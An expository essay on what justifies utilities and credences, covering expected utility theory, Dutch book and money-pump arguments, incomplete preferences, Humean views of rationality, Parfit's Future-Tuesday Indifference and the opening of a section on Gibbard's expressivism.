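# What justifies a utility function or a set of credences: Gibbard, Broome and Bratman on rational evaluation

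## What utilities and credences are, and what consistency leaves open

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with what the agent wants and believes. In its standard form, expected utility theory, each possible outcome of an option gets a number for how much the agent wants it. Each number is weighted by how likely the agent thinks the outcome is, and the agent should choose the option with the highest total. The theory's rules require only that the agent's wants and beliefs not clash with one another, so someone whose wants and beliefs are bizarre but consistent breaks none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) therefore calls the theory "a minimal account of rationality". It does not address which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable.

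Philosophers disagree about how much can be said on those outside questions. One view, rooted in David Hume, holds that what a person ultimately wants cannot be rationally criticized, except perhaps when the wants conflict. Allan Gibbard, John Broome and Michael Bratman have each tried to say more, and they differ over what to add. Their proposals make sense only in light of the formal theory, so this section begins with that theory.

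### Preferences, credences and expected utility

A preference is a comparison. A traveller prefers the train to the car if she finds the train more desirable or more worth choosing. Some economists use "preference" to mean only what a person chooses or is disposed to choose, but most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. The difference matters here because a person can have good or bad grounds for a judgment, and it is much less clear what it would mean to have grounds for a bare disposition.

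A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number.

Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a person wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She has a credence of 0.5 that the boat is seaworthy and 0.5 that it isn't. Her utilities are as follows.

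| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column comes from multiplying each utility by the credence in its column and adding up: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. In general, where p is the agent's credence in a state of the world S and u is the utility of the outcome O that an act A would have in that state,

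EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ).

She should go to sea, but this answer depends on both her credence and her utilities. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy drops to 0.4, the expected utility of living on it falls to 92 and she should stay at home. The break-even credence is 4/9, or about 0.44. If she keeps the credence of 0.5 but dreads storm damage enough to give it a utility of −50, the expected utility of living on the boat is 75 and she should again stay at home. The calculation is no help in judging whether 0.5 is a sensible credence for a boat of that age and condition, or whether she should give a year at sea a utility of 200.

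### Where the utilities come from

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences alone can supply numbers like the sailor's 200 and 20, provided that the agent has preferences over lotteries as well as over plain outcomes. A lottery, in their sense, is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms, four in this case, can be described as maximizing expected utility.

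Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.

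Continuity requires that when an agent ranks three options from worst to best, the agent finds some gamble between the worst and the best exactly as good as the middle one. No outcome can then be so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would presumably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

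Independence is the rule that an agent's preference between two options should stay the same when each is combined with the same chance of a third. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice, since the juice is common to both. The rule seems plausible, but many people break it when they face a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and they do not seem irrational for doing so.

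The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose, for example, that someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can't tell from that ranking alone how large the gaps between them are. To find out, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok must have a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

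The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have received 4, and those numbers would describe her preferences equally well. We can replace any utility function u with au + b, where a is greater than 0, without changing anything about the agent. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in the size of a degree and in where they put zero. It therefore makes no sense to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. But the ratio between two gaps stays the same, so the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on either scale.

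We also cannot use the numbers to compare one person's utility with another's. Two travellers could share all these preferences, including those over lotteries, while one thinks Cardiff is a wonderful destination and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

### Credences from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with probabilities attached, but ordinary choices, such as those involving boats, do not. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory for ordinary choices, where the agent has to supply the probabilities as well. Savage separated states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains.

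Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from her preferences among bets, on the grounds that people would rather stake a good prize on a likelier event. If someone would sooner win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference is safe only if the prize is worth as much to her when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails, and her choice of side doesn't depend on which prize is at stake. Savage made both conditions axioms and added others, including the sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, they determine one probability function and a utility function, again free only in its scale and zero point, which together represent her as maximizing expected utility.

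Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had sketched a similar result in 1926, and his method gives an actual number. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, reconstructs it. Take a best outcome b, a worst outcome w and a middling outcome m, chosen so that the agent is indifferent between having m for certain and having a bet that pays b if some event E happens and w if it does not. Then

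credence in E = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Suppose someone with the holiday utilities above is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a ticket that takes them to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. Their credence in rain is then 3/4. The other scale gives the same credence, since (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

It is uncertain how much such a derivation reveals about a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and still be quite disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires. Thoma distinguishes realists from constructivists. Realists think of utility as a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire. Constructivists, including Savage, think of utilities and probabilities as a convenient way of writing down preferences. For a constructivist,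 asking what justifies a utility function is just asking what justifies the preferences behind it. A realist can also ask whether the agent's desires have the strength they ought to have.

### Two ways to lose for certain

Agents who break the rules may accept a series of deals that is certain to leave them worse off. The best-known example for credences is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it will not, and that she will buy or sell bets at prices proportional to her credences. She pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back 1 of the 1.20 she paid and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences had been 0.4, she would have sold the two tickets for 0.80 and had to pay out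 1. Even small errors can guarantee a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.51, who pays $1.02 for a certain dollar.

Her mistake was to break one of the axioms of probability. Credences must not fall below 0, a logical truth must have credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Since rain and no rain exclude each other and one of them has to happen, the two credences must add up to 1. The Dutch book theorem is the general result that, for any set of betting odds that violates the axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy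 sets out the converse with its qualifications.

The money pump is the corresponding device for preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit has three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But she prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges her $20 each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

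A recruit who foresaw the whole sequence would avoid this loss. She would know that taking B leads straight back to A with less money, so she would stop at C, which she prefers to A anyway. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean tells the recruit in advance that she may pay a small fee now to keep A for good. If she declines, she may have B for good, and if she declines that too, she may exchange A for C. She would keep A for free if she refused all three. But suppose she reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying the fee to keep A, and she prefers to pay as long as the fee is small. So she pays for something she could have had for free, even though she knew all the offers in advance.

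Philosophers dispute whether losses of this kind show that every rational agent must satisfy the axioms, and some defend the probability axioms by appealing to the accuracy of beliefs rather than to losses.

### Two consistent agents

Suppose two people obey every axiom. One of them, Ruth, has ordinary aims. She wants good health, the company of her friends and enough money, and she dislikes pain whenever it comes. Her credences roughly follow sources such as the weather forecast and the safety record of airlines.

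Otto dislikes pain as much as Ruth does, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented this trait, known as Future-Tuesday Indifference, to test whether a preference could be irrational in itself. Otto also has a credence of 0.99 that it will rain frogs tomorrow.

A dentist offers Ruth and Otto the same choice between a slight twinge on Wednesday and an hour of agony on Tuesday. Suppose the twinge has a utility of −1 for both. Ruth gives the agony a utility of −100, so she chooses Wednesday. Otto gives it 0, so he chooses Tuesday, which is the correct choice by his own utilities.

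The theorems guarantee that Otto has made no formal error. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result holds in both directions, so if you assign any numbers to the outcomes and rank lotteries by their expected value, the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. Otto's preferences contain no cycle, so the dean's method does not work on him. His credences of 0.99 for frogs and 0.01 for no frogs add up to 1. He will pay 0.99 for a ticket worth 1 if the frogs arrive, and he will almost certainly lose his money, but the loss is not guaranteed and the price was fair by his own credences.

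Time need not correct Otto's preferences or his credences. If his preferences changed at midnight and he regretted the appointment on Tuesday, his earlier and later selves would be working against each other. The philosopher Sharon Street raises this complication, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes it up. To set it aside, suppose that his preferences do not change, and that even in the dentist's chair he would book the same hour again. A few days without frogs need not change his mind about the weather either, because what he learns from them depends on his prior, the credences he starts from before he takes in the evidence. On his prior, every day without frogs may make frogs the next day more likely, and such a prior can obey the probability axioms too.

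Otto's two oddities, one in preferences and one in credences, are independent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a delivery drone. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but even with a harmless goal it is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. An account of what is wrong with Otto has to cover both preferences and credences, and one explanation may not work for both.

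### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality. A person is structurally rational when her attitudes fit together, whatever they are about. She is substantively rational when she responds correctly to reasons, for example by believing what her evidence supports (Way 2022, reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*). Consistency in the decision theorist's sense is one kind of structural rationality. Otto has it, but most people would deny that he is substantively rational.

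Less fanciful cases show the same split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) mentions people who believe in astrology and people who bet their life savings on a horse. Calling them irrational means judging that there are strong reasons against what they believe or intend, which requires knowing something about their evidence and circumstances. We can identify structural faults without that knowledge. If someone intends to go to medical school and believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, but does not intend to take it, she is being inconsistent, whether or not medicine would suit her.

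Distinguishing consistency from responding to reasons also avoids the conclusion that people can give themselves reasons for atrocities just by intending them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. These attitudes are inconsistent. If every such inconsistency were a failure to respond to reasons, Jo would have a strong reason to use the cleaver. Darwall avoided this result by treating consistency as a separate requirement that implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do.

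Some philosophers argue that believing against the evidence is a form of incoherence, because a person's evidence is part of her mental life. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a narrower idea of coherence. On their view, a baseball fan who overrates his evidence that the Orioles will win today has a belief with too little support, but none of his attitudes clash as long as he does not notice this. If they are right, Otto can sincerely misjudge the evidence about frogs without being incoherent.

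Broome accepts the distinction but uses "rationality" only for the structural side. In his example, Lois does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on the state of a person's mind and is different from responding to reasons. On his usage, Otto might count as rational and still want what he ought not to want. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, since Broome does not deny that people ought to do what their reasons support.

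### Three questions about Otto

Calling Otto irrational raises three questions. The first is what the word means. The speaker may be reporting a fact about Otto, like his height, or taking a stand on how to live and what to believe. The second is which attitudes are irrational, for example whether indifference to Tuesdays is, and whether an unusual passion for stamps is too. The third is what reason Otto has to be rational, which he can still ask even if he grants the meaning and accepts the verdict.

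People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Two people might agree about every case, including Otto's, but hold opposite theories of what they are doing when they make those judgments. They might also agree on both the theory and the cases but disagree about whether anyone has a reason to comply.

Gibbard, who taught at the University of Michigan, works mainly on what it means to call a preference or a belief rational. He holds that to do so is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Broome, an economist who became a moral philosopher at Oxford, argues that the axioms of decision theory rule out very little until someone has judged which differences between outcomes can rationally matter. Bratman, a philosopher of action at Stanford, starts from the fact that people make plans. He argues that their plans and standing policies help determine what they value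 and give them a reason to keep their attitudes coherent.

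## The view that consistency is all rationality asks

Many philosophers and economists would say that Otto has made no mistake that reasoning could correct. They think rationality requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, and likewise her credences, but places no further constraint on what she ultimately wants. Philosophers call this the moderate Humean view. A more extreme Humean would drop even the consistency requirement.

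### From Hume to Savage

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can only work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and discover facts. Both activities produce beliefs, which are true or false. A desire, such as thirst, does not represent the world as being a certain way, so it cannot be false, and Hume concluded that it cannot conflict with reason either. He therefore accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that she wrongly thinks is delicious, and that people can choose means that will not achieve their ends. Even then, he thought, only the belief is strictly unreasonable.

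The modern view requires more than Hume did. Hume denied that actions could be rational or irrational at all, though Sugden (2006) points out in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* that readers often credit him with the theory that a choice is rational if it best satisfies the chooser's desires, given her beliefs. Sugden thinks Hume's account of action is complete without the idea of rational action. A moderate Humean, like Hume, does not judge ultimate ends, but adds rules of consistency, and those rules need their own defence.

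Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) treats the laws of probability as laws of consistency for partial beliefs, arguing that a cunning bettor could take money from anyone who broke them. Ramsey did not think consistency was enough, and the last part of the essay assesses habits of forming beliefs by how well they lead to the truth. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held the more radical view that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief, and that any set of them that avoids a sure loss is admissible. Savage took a similar attitude to preferences. He compared his axioms to logic, which people can use to find inconsistencies in their beliefs but not to learn what to believe.

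In *Rational Preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier argued that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must make up a very large part of their account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes the Humean thesis as the claim that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's ends, is the only kind of practical rationality. But the advice to take the means to your ends doesn't much help someone who has several ends, cares about them unequally and is unsure which means will work. Expected utility theory covers such cases without judging the ends.

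### Why the view appeals

A critic who thinks that Otto ought to mind pain on Tuesdays has to explain what makes this true and how anyone could know it. The Humean needs only facts about Otto's attitudes, plus some logic and arithmetic. The Humean view also leaves room for differences of taste. Someone who spends every weekend and most of her salary on stamps may puzzle her friends, but they would have trouble saying what mistake she is making.

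The Humean can still criticize people who defeat their own aims. Neth describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), who offered people a choice between two lotteries:

| Lottery | Chances |
|---|---|
| First | 5% of $12, 5% of $14, 90% of $96 |
| Second | 10% of $12, 5% of $90, 85% of $96 |

For any sum you pick, the first lottery gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. The chance of winning at least $14, for example, is 95% in the first and 90% in the second. Most subjects chose the second. If they wanted as much money as possible, they made a mistake by their own standards, and we can say so without judging whether money is worth wanting.

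Savage gave an example from his own experience. When he first met the pair of choices that Allais had devised, he gave the answers that break the independence rule. Savage pictured the choices as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. With the prizes that Neth uses, they look like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
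| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and option 4 to option 3, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both preferences. For the first, 0.11 times the utility of $1 million must be greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million (setting the utility of winning nothing at 0), and for the second it must be smaller. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose within each pair, and once you ignore them the two pairs are identical. After Savage laid out the tickets in this way, he reversed his preference between options 3 and 4 and felt that he had corrected an error.

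The Humean would like all rational criticism to work this way, since Savage needed nobody else's values to see his mistake. But some people study the table and keep their original preferences. They may say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. If so, the "nothing" under option 2 is a different outcome from the "nothing" under option 4, and they have not broken the rule. Yet anyone can excuse any set of choices by redescribing the outcomes finely enough. Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable because Humeans cannot limit such redescription without judging which differences matter.

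The money pump and the Dutch book do not depend on whether a person feels a clash on reflection. An obvious reply to them is that most of us will never meet the scheming dean. Gustafsson answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the structure of the recruit's preferences is at fault, and the loss they lead to is only a symptom. Given those preferences, paying the dean at the first offer may well be the best she can do. A Humean can accept this diagnosis, because the recruit is worse off by her own standards.

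### Are the utilities real?

Representation theorems show that we can describe anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms as maximizing expected utility, that is, as weighing how much they want things by how likely they think them. A Humean might also argue from this that consistent people actually do weigh things this way, but the theorems don't establish that, because other descriptions fit the same preferences equally well.

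The philosopher Lyle Zynda made the point about credences in 2000. The sailor from the previous section has a credence of 0.5 that her boat is seaworthy. If we multiply all her credences by 9 and add 1, they run from 1 to 10, and she believes to degree 5.5 that the boat is seaworthy and to degree 5.5 that it is not. These numbers add up to 11, but she is certain that one or the other is true, and certainty is 10 on this scale, so her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. We can still recover her choices by changing the rule she follows. If she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief and divides the result by 9 before using it to weight the utilities, she will value a year on the boat at 110 and staying at home at 100, as before. Her preferences fit both descriptions, so they do not show that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

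Utilities raise the same problem. The traveller was indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), so Bangkok received a utility of 3/4. Perhaps the strength of her desire for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Or perhaps it is only halfway, and she dislikes gambling with her holidays enough to want good odds before she gives up a certainty. Either explanation could produce the same preferences over all the lotteries. Her choices would also fit if we reversed the sign of every utility and supposed that she aims for the lowest expected total, which would mean she is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that this kind of ambiguity persists even if we favour simpler explanations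 of behaviour.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg pressed the general objection in 2011. Real people violate the axioms, so the theorems do not apply to them. Even if someone obeyed the axioms, we would need a reason to think that the theorem's numbers matched the strengths of her actual beliefs and desires. We could instead define her credences and utilities as those numbers, but then it is hard to see how the instruction to maximize expected utility could guide anyone. As Neth explains, a person who obeys the axioms already prefers the options that maximize her expected utility, and on this definition a person who violates them has no utility function to maximize.

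One response is that decision theory's only advice is to obey the axioms. Neth associates this response with Dreier and finds it unattractive, because people are almost bound to break some axiom and would then get no help in making a particular choice. The response is less damaging for the moderate Humean. A Humean who is a constructivist about utilities always took them to be only a summary of preferences. But she can no longer argue that people should obey the axioms because doing so gives their desires the right weight. She has to defend each axiom directly, and completeness is the hardest for her to defend.

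### Must a rational person be able to compare everything?

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and Lederman (2023) notes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that many have defended his view since. Humeans have a particular reason to worry about completeness. If a person's preferences do not have to match any facts about value, it is unclear why she must have a preference, or a settled indifference, about every pair of things. If she has neither about even one pair, no utility function represents her preferences.

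A person who always chooses something when they have to may still have incomplete preferences, as Elliott Thornley explains in *there are no coherence theorems* (2023). Imagine that you can have one of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and you don't care which. If someone adds a dollar to one of the pots, you will want that one, so you were indifferent. Now imagine that you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may well still have no preference, although you would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone. Thornley and Gustafsson call this a preferential gap. You might toss a coin in both cases, but only your attitude to the pots satisfies completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens examine tests of this kind in *Small amendment arguments* (2025) and conclude that they need not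 reveal any problem for rational choice.

A defender of completeness needs a money pump to show that gaps are irrational. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple one in 1997. Suppose you own the egg, and a dealer tells you in advance about two offers.

```
Offer 1: swap the egg for the album?
├─ no  → you end with the egg
└─ yes → Offer 2: swap the album for the egg less $1?
         ├─ no  → you end with the album
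         └─ yes → you end with the egg less $1
```

You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you might swap the egg for the album. You also have no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so you might then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. You would have paid a dollar for an egg you already owned. But your preferences do not force you to make the second swap. You could keep the album and lose no money.

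Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for a swindler and builds a stronger one in *Money-Pump Arguments*. You again start with the egg and know all the offers in advance, and the gap is wide enough that a couple of dollars doesn't affect it.

```
Offer 1: pay $1 to keep the egg for good?
├─ yes → you end with the egg less $1
└─ no  → Offer 2: pay $2 to keep the egg for good?
         ├─ yes → you end with the egg less $2
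         └─ no  → Offer 3: swap the egg for the album?
                  ├─ yes → you end with the album
                  └─ no  → Offer 4: swap the egg for the album less $1?
                           ├─ yes → you end with the album less $1
                           └─ no  → you end with the egg
```

You could keep the egg for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson argues that you will instead pay the first dollar if you follow a rule of caution. The rule is to accept an offer if refusing it might leave you with something worse and could not leave you with anything you prefer, assuming you make no irrational choices later.

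We can work backwards from offer 4, where you have no preference and so might accept or refuse. At offer 3, refusing the album might leave you with the album less a dollar and could not get you anything you prefer to the album, so you would take it. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and you might choose either. At offer 1, refusing might leave you with the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and could not get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1, so you pay.

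The argument depends on the rule of caution, which Gustafsson defends by returning to Chang's two swaps. Anyone who makes both swaps has acted irrationally, he says, because she ends up with less than she could have kept. At least one of the swaps must therefore have been irrational. It cannot have been the second, because by then she could no longer keep the original egg and had no preference between her remaining options. So the first swap was irrational. And since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what a person does afterwards, the first swap is irrational even for someone who goes on to keep the album.

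Thornley rejects the step about the second choice. He proposes that people with gaps in their preferences follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. If you swap the egg for the album, you then refuse the egg less a dollar, because you have already turned down the egg. The policy also defeats Gustafsson's longer scheme. Having refused to pay $1, you will not pay $2, and if you then refuse the album, you will not accept the album less a dollar. You end up with the album or the egg and lose nothing, which removes the danger that made it seem cautious to pay at offer 1.

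The policy would be little use if it sometimes made you act against your preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know the offers in advance and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you turned down A and now face a choice between B and C. You prefer B to C, but the policy rules out B because you prefer A to B. Since your preferences are transitive, you also prefer A to C. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and if you had foreseen this choice, you would have taken A.

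Sami Petersen extends the result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow any plan it still finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan it still finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule avoids sure losses even when it is uncertain what will happen. The agent's preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

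Gustafsson answers that the policy gives weight to something that no longer matters. Once the egg has gone, the fact that you could have kept it is a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket for a play you are not enjoying. The dispute is mainly about his assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. This assumption is very plausible when a person prefers one of her remaining options. If she would rather leave the theatre, the price of the ticket is a bad reason to stay. But the person holding the album has no preference between her remaining options, so considering the past does not override one. She needs some way to choose, and if she ignores what she gave up, she may end up worse off by her own standards. A Humean, who judges people by their own standards, therefore has little basis for calling the policy irrational.

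Another worry is that the policy in effect fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. If you will always refuse the egg minus a dollar once you have swapped the egg for the album, you seem to have acquired a preference for the album. Petersen replies with the case of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but at the start it could have gone either way. An agent that meets options it has never considered may come to behave as if it had filled some of its gaps. But Petersen proves that, in a simple class of such cases, some gaps always remain, however many choices the agent faces.

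If Thornley and Petersen are right, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity are weakened too, because they all assume that preferences are complete. Giving up completeness also gives a more direct reason to doubt independence. Lederman imagines a consumer who would like one more apple and one more orange. She is offered two trades, one that gains her four apples and loses her two oranges, and another that gains her four oranges and loses her two apples, and she cannot compare either with what she has now. A coin toss between the trades would bring her, on average, one extra apple and one extra orange, so it seems that she should want to toss. But the toss will leave her with one of the trades, and she prefers neither to what she has now.

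Lederman proves that, under natural assumptions about the gaps in a person's preferences, the independence axiom conflicts with the principle that you should not prefer one lottery to another unless you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman gives up independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. A Humean who tolerates gaps has to choose between these two principles, though both look like requirements of consistency.

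Chrisoula Andreou would relax the requirements on preferences further. On her view, which Thoma (2024) discusses in *Preferences*, a rational person may have disorderly preferences and must sometimes choose against them to avoid defeating herself. Accepting this would change the moderate Humean view considerably, because rationality would then depend less on how a person's preferences fit together and more on how she manages them.

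### Agony on a Tuesday

Even if all these disputes turned out well for the Humean and we had an agreed list of axioms, Otto would still satisfy them. Parfit introduced the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man does not think that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and he has no superstition about the day. He knows that he will be the one in pain, and when Tuesday comes he dislikes the agony as much as anyone would. Yet he doesn't care about it beforehand, and the only reason he gives is that it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought it obvious that this preference was irrational. Someone who cares less about pain in the distant future at least draws a distinction we can understand, whereas the name of the day has no bearing on how bad an agony is.

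Sharon Street defended the Humean answer in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She accepts that a perfectly consistent person with this indifference would have no reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday. But she thinks we are confident in Parfit's verdict because we picture a different kind of person. Anyone we actually met who talked like this would almost certainly be confused, or have other concerns that his indifference frustrated, such as wanting to be fit for work on Wednesday. Parfit's man, unlike Otto, also changes his preferences when Tuesday arrives. A Humean can point to that conflict without claiming that agony is bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

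To test the Humean view, we have to remove all such conflicts, and Street argues that we are then imagining a creature very unlike any human being. Evolution gave us a strong concern about future pain, and we have never had to deal with anyone who had no such concern about pain on one day of the week. She suggests that once we picture this creature properly, it will seem strange, but we will be less sure that it is making a mistake.

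Parfit's supporters can reply that their complaint rests on the reason the agony itself gives Otto to avoid it, not on the strangeness. Making him more consistent does not weaken that reason. They can also doubt that unfamiliarity makes our judgment unreliable, since we seem able to judge the case by thinking about what agony is like. Street would answer that this judgment comes from our own concern about future pain, which Otto lacks when the pain will fall on a Tuesday. Neither side can appeal to the formal theory here, because the example stipulates that Otto satisfies it.

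If Humeans added a rule against arbitrary distinctions to their view, someone would have to decide which distinctions are arbitrary. Otto sees a difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, and calling that distinction arbitrary would be a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the Humean view was meant to avoid.

Street does not take this way out, and she applies the same reasoning to Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. She holds that such a person, if he existed, would have reason to torture people. We could hate him and would have every reason to stop him, but we could not truthfully tell him that he had made a mistake. Many people find this much harder to accept than her conclusion about Tuesdays, because Otto's indifference hurts only him.

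## Gibbard on what it means to call a preference or belief rational

Parfit's supporters and Street disagree about whether it is a mistake not to care about agony on a future Tuesday. Allan Gibbard starts by asking what it means to call this indifference irrational. He argues in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that a person who calls an act, a belief or a feeling rational expresses her acceptance of norms that permit it. By a norm he means a rule or standard about what to do, think or feel. Someone who calls Otto's preference irrational therefore expresses her acceptance of norms that forbid it.

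When she says that ignoring Tuesdays is irrational, she is describing neither Otto's preference nor herself. Otto cannot agree with her and keep his own norms. He could if she had said "I accept norms against ignoring Tuesdays", because he would only be agreeing that she accepts them.

Gibbard's view is a form of expressivism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, expressivists explain what claims in some area mean by the states of mind those claims express, which they take to be unlike ordinary beliefs. In the 1930s A. J. Ayer held that moral claims express feelings, much as a boo or a cheer does. Gibbard replaces feelings with the acceptance of norms, partly because people judge their own feelings. Someone terrified of a harmless spider can also think her terror makes no sense.

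Two people can agree that an act would best satisfy Otto's preferences and still disagree about whether it is rational. If "rational" were defined in ordinary factual terms, for example as "best satisfying the person's preferences", one of them would just be misusing a word. Other philosophers say that rationality is a special property that science cannot detect. Gibbard wants to explain judgments about rationality as part of the natural world, and he doubts that anyone could explain how we think about such a property.

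### Accepting a norm

Gibbard's explanation depends on an account of accepting a norm. He suggests that our ancestors gained from being able to discuss situations they were not yet in and agree on what to do. To accept a norm is to be in whatever state of mind leads a person to speak up for it in free discussion and to be guided by it later. If friends discuss famine relief, conclude that they should contribute, and give money when the next famine comes, the norm has guided them. A smoker who lights up out of habit may not accept any norm that permits smoking.

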